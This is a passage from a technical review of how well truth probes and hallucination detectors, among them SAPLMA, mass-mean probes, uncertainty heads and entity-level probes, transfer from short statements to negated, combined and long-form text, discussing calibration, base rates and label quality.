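A threshold of 0.5 is stricter on this test than it sounds, because a probe that worked on affirmative statements but whose scores didn't change with the word "not" would rank the negated ones backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Anything above 0.5 means that the negation moved the scores a long way in the right direction. But a probe at 0.55 would also count as a success, even though it ranks the false statement above the true one in 45% of pairs.

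In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already reported that such probes fail on negation. They rebuilt the SAPLMA probe on LLaMA 30b, an older 60-layer model. They first trained it on affirmative statements about other topics. In a second round, they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from one other topic. The table gives accuracy, where chance is about 50%.

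| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, first round | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, second round | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, first round | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, second round | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

These numbers are also favourable because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes each time. If a probe ignored "not" completely, its 82% accuracy on the original facts would become about 18% on the negated ones. The 37% to 41% in the first round therefore suggests that the probe's output depends somewhat on the negation, but mostly on whether the things named in the sentence belong together.

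Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely coincides with truth in the training data. They doubt that better training data would fully solve this. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, they note that people can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. For such statements, "true", "commonly believed" and "found in many textbooks" give nearly the same labels. Bao and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their probes likely capture an overlap between accepted human beliefs and objective facts.

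Bao and colleagues, though, attribute failures on negation to the language model rather than the probe. Probes succeed on more topics in more capable models, and from Llama 2 13B Chat upwards the choice among the four probes hardly matters. One of the researchers behind the mass-mean probe reports a similar pattern in a comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise*. Among Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes seemed to generalise better in the larger ones.

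This reply is plausible but not conclusive. LLaMA 30b has 33 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 2 13B, where the probes succeeded on four topics. It is older, though, so it may still be the weaker model. The experiments also differ in the layers probed and the measures used. Levinstein and Herrmann read only the last few layers, while Bao and colleagues read a layer less than halfway up. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports that the best probe for the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22. Accuracy depends on where the threshold lies, so the probes may rank true statements above false ones somewhat better than the second-round figures of 53% to 63% suggest. A misplaced threshold can't explain the first-round figures on negated facts, because on its own it would give about 50% on a balanced set. Running the same probes on a middle layer of LLaMA 30b would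 help separate these explanations, but Bao and colleagues did not include that model.

Another option is to change the probe. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argue in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which flips when a statement is negated. Their classifier accounts for this and separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. When Bao and colleagues tried it on yes-or-no questions, its output resembled the mass-mean probe's.

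### Combined statements

All later tests use Llama 3.1 8B as the main model and a training set of both affirmative and negated statements on all six topics. The first test joins two affirmative statements with "and" or "or". All four probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. They did notably better with "and" than with "or" on animals, element symbols and Spanish translations.

The "and" sentences are the closest thing in the study to an answer with several claims, since one false part makes the whole false. Here, however, an AUROC above 0.5 is a low bar. Imagine a probe that responds only to the second half of the sentence. If each half is true half the time, independently, every true "and" sentence has a true second half, and so does one in three of the false ones. The AUROC is then

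$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.83$$

although the probe has missed half the content. The figure for "or" is the same.

A probe that only counted the true halves of a combined statement would have a perfect AUROC on both the "and" set and the "or" set, without distinguishing "and" from "or". For example, it could give 0 when neither half is true, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are. These scores rank every true statement above every false one within each set, but 0.5 is the wrong probability for a statement with one true half, which is false with "and" and true with "or". Bao and colleagues report only AUROC for combined statements, which can't reveal this error. The facts in the test statements also occur in the training statements, so only their combination is new.

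### Questions answered from memory

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions per subject and paired each once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, giving 5,700 pairs. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself. The probes' input again came only from the final token, which in MMLU belongs to an answer such as "B".

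Bao and colleagues also varied the prompt. For MMLU, it contained no solved examples, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones. For TriviaQA, it contained 5 or 20 examples. Adding examples generally improved the ranking, and on MMLU the wrong examples had nearly the same effect as the correct ones. They infer that the probe's score applies to the final question and answer, with the earlier text serving as context. This is useful when the earlier text consists of examples, but in a long answer the earlier claims also need checking.

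Calibration did not follow the ranking. More examples improved calibration only for the SVM on TriviaQA. The SVM was the best probe for both ranking and calibration, and Platt scaling is a likely reason for its calibration. Bao and colleagues present the AUROC, ECE and Brier scores for questions and summaries in charts and print few values, but an experiment on filtering answers indicates the size of the effect.

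In that experiment, they kept only the TriviaQA answers that the SVM gave a probability above 0.5 of being true. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.29% to 64.06% while keeping 80.26% of the sampled answers. These figures imply that about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, and that the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. A yes-or-no decision with these rates has an AUROC of 0.64. The full scores probably rank answers better than that, because they also distinguish among the accepted answers.

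Bao and colleagues also trained probes on 70% of the MMLU pairs and tested them on the rest. Surprisingly, these probes generally had a lower AUROC than the ones trained on simple statements. This is good evidence that a probe can learn something from simple statements that carries over to exam questions. Bao and colleagues suggest that such statements could serve as a general training set for judging harder material.

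However, the comparison is less impressive for several reasons. The MMLU probes had about 4,000 training pairs for 4,096 input numbers, so they could easily fit accidental patterns. The statement set is hardly larger, but its labels are probably cleaner. Llama 3.1 8B is more likely to have learned what a salmon is than the answer to a law question, and a label is of little use for training the probe when the model hasn't learned the fact. Bao and colleagues also chose layer 12 because it separates true statements from false ones, which favours the statements. The comparison uses AUROC, so MMLU training might still give better probabilities on MMLU. Without a comparison with MSP, it is also unclear how much the probes add to the model's own token probabilities.

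### Answers and summaries based on a passage

The last tests put the relevant information into the prompt. The materials differ in ways that affect what the results mean.

| Dataset | Text in the prompt | What the probe judges | Where the false examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, 1,000 questions | A science passage and answer options | The letter of an option | A random wrong option |
| BoolQ | A passage, with or without answer options | "Yes" or "No" | The correct answer, flipped |
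| XSum, 998 summaries | A BBC article | A one-sentence summary | A separate collection of hallucinated summaries |

Bao and colleagues' only length limit was to keep XSum examples of up to 8,192 tokens. This excluded almost none of them, since they started with 500 false summaries and a true one for each, and ended with 998. Articles average 431 words, so a prompt without solved examples is well under the limit. A prompt with three solved examples contains four articles, or roughly 1,700 words. The input is therefore much longer than a training statement, but the output is not. It is a single letter or word in SciQ and BoolQ, and Narayan and colleagues report an average of about 23 words for XSum summaries.

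Answer options and solved examples improved the ranking for most probes across the three datasets. The SVM had the best Brier scores. Logistic regression and the perceptron varied more between runs, which Bao and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

Solved examples improved ranking but worsened calibration in four cases: logistic regression on SciQ and BoolQ, the perceptron on BoolQ, and the mass-mean probe on XSum. Bao and colleagues assume that the probes became overconfident. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have added the examples and made the probabilities less reliable. On Mistral 7B, adding answer options to BoolQ or the first example to XSum worsened both ranking and calibration, and Bao and colleagues again suspect that a weak model is the cause.

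The calibration test was also easier than real use would be, because the base rate hardly changed between training and testing. About half the training statements are true, and Bao and colleagues balanced the test sets so that about half the answers and summaries are too. TriviaQA is close to balanced, at 55% correct. If 95% of the claims in a real set of summaries were right, the same evidence that justifies a confidence of 0.8 on balanced data would justify 0.99. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 on balanced data, so its Brier score of 0.25 is the more useful baseline.

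The XSum result needs particular caution because the true and false summaries have different authors. The true ones are opening lines written by BBC journalists, while the false ones come from a dataset in which annotators marked hallucinations in the output of summarisation systems. A probe could separate the two groups partly by style, since awkward or repetitive phrasing would be a sign that a system wrote the summary. A better test would use faithful and unfaithful summaries from the same system. Some of the opening lines may also be unfaithful, since they can contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. Finally, the probe was tested on summaries that Llama 3.1 8B had read but not written, whereas an uncertainty estimator in use would have to assess the model's own writing.

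SciQ and BoolQ have no such difference in style, but they do not settle whether a probe measures faithfulness to the passage or factual truth. Bao and colleagues stress that following a false passage faithfully is acceptable when the task is to report what it contains. But the passages in SciQ and BoolQ describe the real world, so the answer that agrees with the passage is normally also true, and the model may know it without reading the passage. A probe that measured only factual truth could therefore do well on both datasets. A test of faithfulness needs passages that contradict what the model knows, such as an article that places Paris in Italy, with a question about where Paris is.

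### How a passage moves the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used such passages. They did not test whether a probe transfers, but measured how the representation of truth changes when a prompt contains a relevant text. For each statement they wrote prompts that told the model to support or refute it, with and without a passage. Subtracting the hidden state for the false completion from the one for the true completion gives a truth vector. With $v$ for the vector without the passage and $v'$ for the vector with it, the angle between them is

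$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert}\right)$$

The experiment covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The passages ranged from short pieces of evidence, averaging 51 words, to company descriptions averaging 658. In early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers and was smallest around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In later layers it stayed level or grew again, depending on the dataset, and it never reached zero.

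For a linear probe, the angle matters because the score depends only on the part of the vector that lies along the probe's own direction. If that direction matches $v$, a passage changes the gap between the true and the false score by the factor

$$\frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\cos\theta$$

At 60 degrees and equal lengths, the gap is half as large. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would become 0.67 and 0.33 if they stay centred on 0.5. The order stays the same in this example, but with real data the other differences between statements don't shrink along with the gap, so the ranking will usually get worse too. At 90 degrees the probe can't separate the pair.

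The results fit those of Bao and colleagues fairly well. Layer 12 is in the range where the two vectors are converging, so a probe there is more likely to keep working when a passage is added than one in an early layer. Adarsh and colleagues also found that a passage usually lengthens the truth vector, especially in the middle layers. A longer vector pushes a probe's scores towards 0 and 1 without necessarily changing their order, which could be why some of the probes became overconfident.

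Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge had a larger effect than those that agreed with it. In the final layer of the Llama model, contradicting passages turned the truth vector 18 degrees further than random Wikipedia text of the same length. Agreeing passages turned it 7 degrees less than random text. SciQ and BoolQ probably resemble the agreeing passages, so Bao and colleagues tested the milder shift.

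However, the angles don't correspond directly to a loss of AUROC. Adarsh and colleagues average over the vectors of single statements, each with details specific to its statement, whereas a probe fits one direction to thousands of statements. Both vectors also include the difference between the paired prompts' instructions, one to support the statement and the other to refute it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the similarity between the directions of probes fitted in different domains predicted almost perfectly how well a probe from one domain worked in another ($R^2 = 0.98$). The measure was a cosine similarity adjusted for the spread of the hidden states. The paper concludes that a model contains truth directions of different generality, some shared by all domains and some specific to one. This would explain why a probe can pass several transfer tests and then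 fail the next. Comparing directions doesn't save any labelling, though, because a developer needs labelled summaries to fit the second probe. Training on more varied data than six topics of short statements may improve transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the diversity of the training datasets mattered more for transfer than the number of examples.

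The position of an error in the text also affects transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained probes on the six-topic statements and tested them on invented conversations with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. The probes transferred well when a short conversation ended with the assistant's false statement, but very poorly when small talk followed it. Training probes on short conversations instead of single statements did not fix this.

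The probes failed because their direction didn't transfer, not because the new format shifted all their scores equally. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens removed any such shift by subtracting the average hidden state for each topic and format before fitting and testing. Without this step, a new format might add 2 to the log-odds of every score, which would turn 0.8 into 0.97 and 0.2 into 0.65. The order would stay the same, but both statements would count as true. The subtraction also means that their probes can't score a single new conversation as they stand, because there is no average to subtract.

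To fix this, they ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed sentence asking the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to longer conversations but slightly lowered accuracy between some of the short formats. An unrelated sentence about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain comes from having every text end the same way. Bao and colleagues had no such sentence after their XSum summaries, but these average only about 23 words, so an error is rarely far from the final token.

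## Uncertainty heads trained on claims from generated biographies

A probe on the final token gives a text one score, however many claims it contains. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, score each atomic claim separately within a longer answer. Their detector, called an uncertainty head or UHead, is a small network that takes a language model's internal signals as input and leaves the model and its output unchanged. They trained it on biographies and tested it on seven other topics, where it usually detected errors better than the methods they compared it with.

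### From a prompt to labelled claims

To make the training data, the team prompted Mistral 7B Instruct to write biographies of fairly famous people, aiming for output that was partly accurate but contained occasional errors. The 3,300 prompts produced 68,241 claims, or about 21 per biography, and about 26% were false.

GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, split each biography into atomic claims. It then labelled every claim as supported, unsupported or unknown, using "unknown" for general remarks whose truth can't sensibly be judged. It reasoned about each claim at length before giving a one-word verdict, which worked better than giving the verdict directly. Labelling the biographies generated by one model cost about $100.

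The model itself generated all the errors in this data, whereas Bao and colleagues trained their probes on statements that the model processed but did not generate. Shelmanov and colleagues avoided invented errors because these may differ from the ones a model makes. Training on another model's errors also worked slightly less well. A head for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.461 on their main measure (explained below) when trained on Gemma's biographies and 0.435 when trained on Mistral's. The best untrained method scored 0.307.

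The labels are a weak point. Human annotators checked 97 English claims and agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of them, but only about 16 of the claims were false, so the check is weak evidence about how reliable an "unsupported" label is. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) checked a similar pipeline on answers written from retrieved documents. About 90% of the pipeline's "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. Many of the questions were chosen for being hard, so the biography labels are probably better than this. But GPT-4o also produced the test labels, so a head can score higher by learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

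### Marking and averaging the claim's tokens

For each token, the uncertainty head receives the attention weights from that token to the few tokens just before it, which measure how strongly the model draws on them, and the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model assigned at that position. For Mistral, a window of two earlier tokens worked best. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads, which are separate from the uncertainty head, so each token has 2,048 attention weights. A learned layer compresses the attention weights and log-probabilities into a shorter vector $\tilde f_t$.

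Suppose the answer says that Madonna won numerous awards, including 20 Grammys, and the head has to judge the number of Grammys. It adds the same learned vector $E$ to every token of that claim $c$ and leaves the other tokens as they are:

$$\tilde f_{t,c} = \tilde f_t + E \cdot \mathbf{1}(t \in c)$$

A transformer with one or two layers then processes the whole sequence, including the prompt, and returns a new vector $h_{t,c}$ for each token. The claim's tokens can therefore take in information from the rest of the answer. The head averages the vectors of the claim's tokens only, and a small classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is false:

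$$h_c = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} h_{t,c} \qquad\qquad u_c = \sigma\bigl(\text{MLP}(h_c)\bigr)$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the claim, MLP is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For the next claim, the head moves the marker and repeats the calculation.

This largely avoids the dilution from averaging over a long answer, because only the claim's own tokens are averaged. The labels are also more precise than in TAD, which uses the quality of the whole answer as the training target for every token.

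The head has about 10 million parameters, according to an earlier version of the paper by Shelmanov and colleagues, and adds about 5% to the running time. The 5% excludes the time needed to split the answer into claims, which the team would do with a small model trained for that task.

### Results on other topics

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random flagging scores roughly the share of false claims in the data rather than 0.5.

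The table shows the results for Mistral. All trained methods learned from biographies only, and each topic has 100 test prompts.

| Topic | Random | Best untrained method | Best other trained method | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.611 | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.468 | 0.487 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.466 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.381 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
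| Books | 0.110 | 0.171 | 0.315 | 0.395 |
| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| Historical events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.295 | 0.369 |

UHead beats the best untrained method by at least 0.10 on every topic. That method is usually claim-conditioned probability, a version of token probability designed to ignore differences in wording. The comparisons are fair because all methods are tested on the same claims within a topic.

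Part of UHead's fall from 0.66 on biographies to 0.37 on historical events is due to the base rate of false claims. A detector that flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a precision of 71% when 29% of claims are false, as in the biographies, but only 43% when 11% are false, as in the texts about events. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. Shelmanov and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much worse UHead ranks claims on new topics. UHead does 2.3 times as well as random flagging on biographies and 3.3 times as well on events, but it covers 52% of the distance from random to perfect on biographies and only 29% on events.

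Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar but less clear-cut. UHead beat every untrained method on all eight topics, though on events the lead was only 0.163 to 0.140, each with a standard deviation of 0.017. Heads trained on Gemma's English biographies also worked on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. In German, UHead scored 0.455 and the best untrained method 0.306, almost the same as in English.

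More varied training data hardly helped. Adding claims from every topic except the one being tested changed Mistral's scores by −0.003 to +0.018. Perhaps the topics are too similar for the added variety to matter, since a biography and a text about a film both list well-known facts about a named subject.

An appendix reports question-answering tests. The biography-trained head scored 0.359 on SciQ, against 0.314 for the best untrained method. On TruthfulQA the lead was only 0.420 to 0.408. On MedQUAD, whose medical answers are long, the head scored 0.555 and plain probability 0.561. The paper's main text mentions the first two datasets but not MedQUAD. The tests have no random baselines, and all five methods on MedQUAD scored between 0.549 and 0.561, so they may all be close to chance. TAD, which also uses attention and probabilities, did very well on MedQUAD after training on it. That makes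 it more likely that UHead's problem was the transfer and not a lack of signal in those inputs, although the two studies use different measures.

### Why attention instead of hidden states

Shelmanov and colleagues compared several kinds of input on biographies that they had kept out of training, and tuned the head separately for each.

| Input to the head | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.582 |
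| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Attention | 0.617 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.589, even though it gave the head more information. The team blames overfitting, in which the head learns details of its training examples that don't help on new ones. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject of a text, which a head could use to memorise, for example, that claims about a certain actor tend to be false. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while heads with attention sometimes had not overfitted after ten.

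Attention weights contain less of this detail. Most of Mistral's attention heads barely correlated with errors, and the strongest correlation was only about 0.3. Still, the 128 most informative heads together did as well as all 1,024.

This is decent evidence that hidden states cause overfitting within biographies, but the comparison did not include other topics. The main results, which do, are mixed on whether hidden states transfer worse. Factoscope, whose inputs include hidden states and which the team rebuilt with the same transformer design, was 0.05 behind UHead on biographies and 0.07 behind on average over the other topics, as expected if hidden states transfer worse. But for SAPLMA, the simple perceptron on hidden states, the gap shrank from 0.12 to 0.09, and SAPLMA was slightly better than UHead on landmarks.

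### What stays the same in these tests

The tests on other topics involve none of the four changes that can come with "longer" text. In both training and testing, the prompt is a single short request, the answers are long (21 to 26 claims each for Mistral), and the head judges one claim at a time. GPT-4o always labels the claims using its general knowledge of the world. The results therefore show that a claim detector can transfer from one subject to another, but not that it can transfer to summarisation, which Shelmanov and colleagues say needs further investigation.

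UHead may be less reliable when the prompt contains a document. Its inputs are attention weights and probabilities, so it can't check a claim against an article's text directly. Its attention window covers only the last two tokens, unlike lookback ratios, which compare attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text. Within each attention head, the weights from one token add up to 1, so when the model draws on an article, less attention is left for the last two tokens, whether or not the claim is right. UHead might wrongly treat this as a sign of an error or of a correct claim, depending on what it learned from biographies.

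The scores may not be accurate probabilities even on biographies, and the paper reports no calibration measure. During tuning, the team tried giving false claims up to five times the weight of true ones. A weight of $w$ pushes the head towards odds of falsehood $w$ times too high. With a weight of 4, a claim with a 20% chance of being false would get a score of 0.5. As with a changed base rate, the order of the claims stays the same but the scores need correcting.

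### Later tests with passages in the prompt

Nobody seems to have published a test of the biography-trained heads on summaries or on answers written from retrieved documents. When Stacey and colleagues retrained the same architecture on other datasets and tested it on summaries and long answers, its ranking was close to chance.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, come closest to a test with documents. They rebuilt UHead as a baseline for their method and trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote its reasoning and a conclusion, and the head gave the whole response one score. The table shows the AUROC on HotpotQA and on three datasets not used to train the head.

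| Dataset | Best untrained method | SAPLMA | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training dataset) | 0.533 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| MuSiQue, questions about several passages | 0.535 | 0.604 | 0.614 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions | 0.598 | 0.714 | 0.726 |
| bAbI, simple reasoning puzzles | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.625 |

UHead kept most of its ranking ability on StrategyQA but lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the other two datasets. It was no better overall than SAPLMA, so the benefit of attention features did not reappear. However, this version had only about 2 million parameters and did not score individual claims. It was also trained on prompts with passages, so the results don't show how a head trained without documents performs when a prompt includes one.

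A proper test would need answers based on documents, with a label for every claim. Fadeeva and colleagues, some of whom also worked on UHead, built such a dataset from 76 questions with three Wikipedia passages each. The labels record both whether a claim is true and whether the passages support it. They did not test UHead on this dataset, but they did test the probability of a claim's tokens, which is closely related to one of UHead's two inputs. Its PRR for finding false claims ranged from −0.03 to 0.26 across four models, so on such answers UHead would probably have to rely mostly on its other input, attention.

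## Detectors trained on short answers and tested on long ones

Shelmanov and colleagues had to pay for labelled biographies to train UHead. Training on trivia questions would be cheaper because they come with answers. Two studies tested detectors trained this way on long answers, with no source document in the test prompts, so the standard of truth stays the same and the main changes are the length of the output and the number of claims in it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on short answers are clearly worse at ranking errors in long text than probes trained on long text. Srey and colleagues consider their probes, which were trained on short answers, a practical starting point. The two studies' results are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

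### Labelling entities with web search

Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that works while the model is still writing, so they labelled entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, instead of atomic claims. Each entity occupies a definite stretch of text. Atomic claims can be extracted only after each sentence is complete, and because they are reworded, they no longer line up with the original tokens.

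The long answers are responses to LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and to an extension about ten times larger that covers specialised topics, biographies, research references and court cases. Each question is followed by a request for as many specific details as possible, so the answers contain many entities that could be wrong.

Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, uses web search to label the entities in each answer as supported, not supported or impossible to check. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated. An entity also has to be right in its context, so a real senator credited with the wrong vote is an error. The median marked span is five tokens long.

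A human annotator who checked 50 spans agreed with 84% of the labels. For a larger check, the team reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it marked. It missed the rest only because it hadn't marked those spans. The later tests score only marked entities, so they leave out any errors the pipeline doesn't mark.

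The false alarms remain in the labels and make AUROC less informative. Suppose that 20% of the marked entities are false. Then another 12.6% are correct but labelled "hallucinated" ($0.8 \times 0.158$), and only 61% of the "hallucinated" labels are right. A perfect detector, scoring every false entity 1 and every correct entity 0, would have an AUROC of only 0.81 against these labels. If half the entities were false, its AUROC would be 0.93. A probe could exceed these values only by predicting some of the annotator's mistakes, for instance by learning that obscure names are hard to verify. Facts from Wikipedia are probably also easier to check than those in a typical answer, so the actual labels may be less accurate than this estimate.

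### From a token's score to an entity's score

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each token, at a layer 95% of the way up the model. It returns the probability $p_t$ that token $t$ belongs to a hallucinated entity. The simplest way to train it is to give every token in a marked span the span's label and treat all other tokens as correct. But in "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and the probe would have to learn that "born" is an error too. Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second term, which looks only at the highest-scoring token in each span $s$:

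$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{t} a_t\,\text{BCE}(y_t, p_t) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{t \in s} p_t\bigr)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label $y$. The weight $a_t$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 elsewhere, because most of a long answer lies outside the marked spans. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and from one token per span by the end. At that point, only one token in a hallucinated entity has to score high, but every token in a supported entity has to score low.

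In testing, too, an entity's score is the maximum over its tokens. Taking the maximum over a whole answer would cause more false alarms as the answer grows, but an entity such as a date has about as many tokens in a one-line reply as in an essay. The probe therefore scores much the same unit in short and long text, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

### Short-trained and long-trained probes

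For the main transfer test, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B with either short TriviaQA answers or long LongFact responses. They varied the number of training examples and ran each setting three times. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on LongFact scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on TriviaQA. On LongFact, the probes trained on TriviaQA improved with more examples but stayed about 0.10 behind at every training size.

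A loss of 0.10 in AUROC is large compared with what probes gain over untrained methods (perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy). The table gives AUROC for the study's main linear probes, which were trained on a mixture of long and short answers.

| Test data | Best untrained method, Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Best untrained method, Llama 3.3 70B | Linear probe, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
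| LongFact, long answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

A probe that scored 0.10 below the 0.854 on LongFact would have an AUROC of about 0.75. Perplexity reaches 0.760 on LongFact without any labels, although the comparison is rough because the main probes had more training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, training a probe on TriviaQA therefore seems to add little or nothing to what token probabilities already show about long answers.

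Probes trained on long answers did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, even though HealthBench's medical answers weren't in their training data. This is encouraging, but the shift from the training data is mild because the training prompts include medical topics.

The way the team built the TriviaQA set probably exaggerates the asymmetry. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removes questions with mixed results, which makes the test easy. Entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.938 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is higher than the linear probe's. When most methods score above 0.9, the losses from transfer will tend to be small.

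The same filter may make TriviaQA worse training data. Training on its short answers exposes a probe only to clear cases, whereas a long answer full of dates and citations presumably contains many facts that the model recalls unreliably. Obeso and colleagues did not test whether keeping the uncertain questions would help.

The long-trained probes had two other advantages. They got more labels from the same number of examples, because a LongFact response contains many labelled entities and a TriviaQA answer contains only one. They were also trained on labels from the web-search annotator that labels the long test, so they could learn its systematic mistakes. The short-trained probes were trained on labels from a language model that compares each TriviaQA answer with the known correct one. Some of the gap of 0.10 may therefore reflect the annotator's mistakes instead of the length of the text.

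Moving from short to long text seems to affect a detector's performance more than changing the language model does. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model. The probes' AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text written by another model than on the model's own text.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report less encouraging results for detectors trained on long answers and tested on short ones. They trained probes on LongFact annotations with Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on TriviaQA answers by Llama 3.1 8B, scoring every token separately. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it caught only 17% of the hallucinated tokens. A small neural network reached 0.92 and caught 69%. These figures need caution because the results table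 gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy for every probe on every dataset, so one column is probably a mistake.

### Choosing features that transfer

Obeso and colleagues kept the probe's input fixed and changed the training data. Srey and colleagues also tested which inputs still work when the training data changes. They used seven benchmarks with about 1,000 examples each: trivia and science questions with short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple-choice questions (ARC and CommonsenseQA).

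Before turning to long answers, Srey and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another. Hidden states and attention worked best as inputs in-distribution but lost most of their lead when the answer format changed, for example from trivia to multiple choice. Larger probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, the opposite of what Liang and Wang found. For the long answers, they selected three more structured inputs and kept the final token's hidden state for comparison.

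The first, Internal Variance, reduces the whole answer to three numbers. One of them measures how far the layers disagree about direction. With $\bar h_l$ for the average hidden state at layer $l$, from the input embedding at layer 0 to the last layer $L$, it is

$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

$V$ is zero if the vectors at all layers point the same way. The second number uses the determinant of the layers' covariance matrix to measure how widely they spread, and the third is the average entropy of the tokens. A linear probe on these inputs has only three weights and an offset, compared with 4,096 weights for a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, so it has little capacity to learn the peculiarities of a benchmark.

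Layer Top-$m$ converts the hidden state at every layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and keeps the ten highest from each. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this gives 320 numbers, which show how early and how strongly the model favours one token.

The lookback ratio compares a token's average attention to each prompt token with its average attention to each token already generated. If a share $a$ of the attention goes to a prompt of $N$ tokens and the rest to the $t-1$ tokens generated so far, the ratio is

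$$R_t = \frac{a/N}{a/N + (1-a)/(t-1)}$$

This ratio depends on length even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. With a prompt of 20 tokens and attention split evenly, it is 0.09 at the third token of the answer and 0.91 at the 201st. The training data for a probe trained on answers of a few words contains almost no examples like the second.

Transfer between short benchmarks was a poor guide to performance on long answers. On Qwen 3 8B, Layer Top-$m$ had an average AUROC of only 0.554 when the answer format changed, compared with 0.746 for Internal Variance. On claims from long answers they were about equal, at 0.687 and 0.681. A developer who chose features by the first test would have rejected Layer Top-$m$, which did best on the second. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes tested on long answers were trained on all seven benchmarks together.

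### Testing on claims about 500 subjects

The team collected long answers from three language models on 500 subjects, such as people, cities and films. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, split the answers into atomic claims and copied the passage each claim came from. GPT-5.4 Mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the claims. The answers from each of the three models yielded about 540 to 980 claims per domain.

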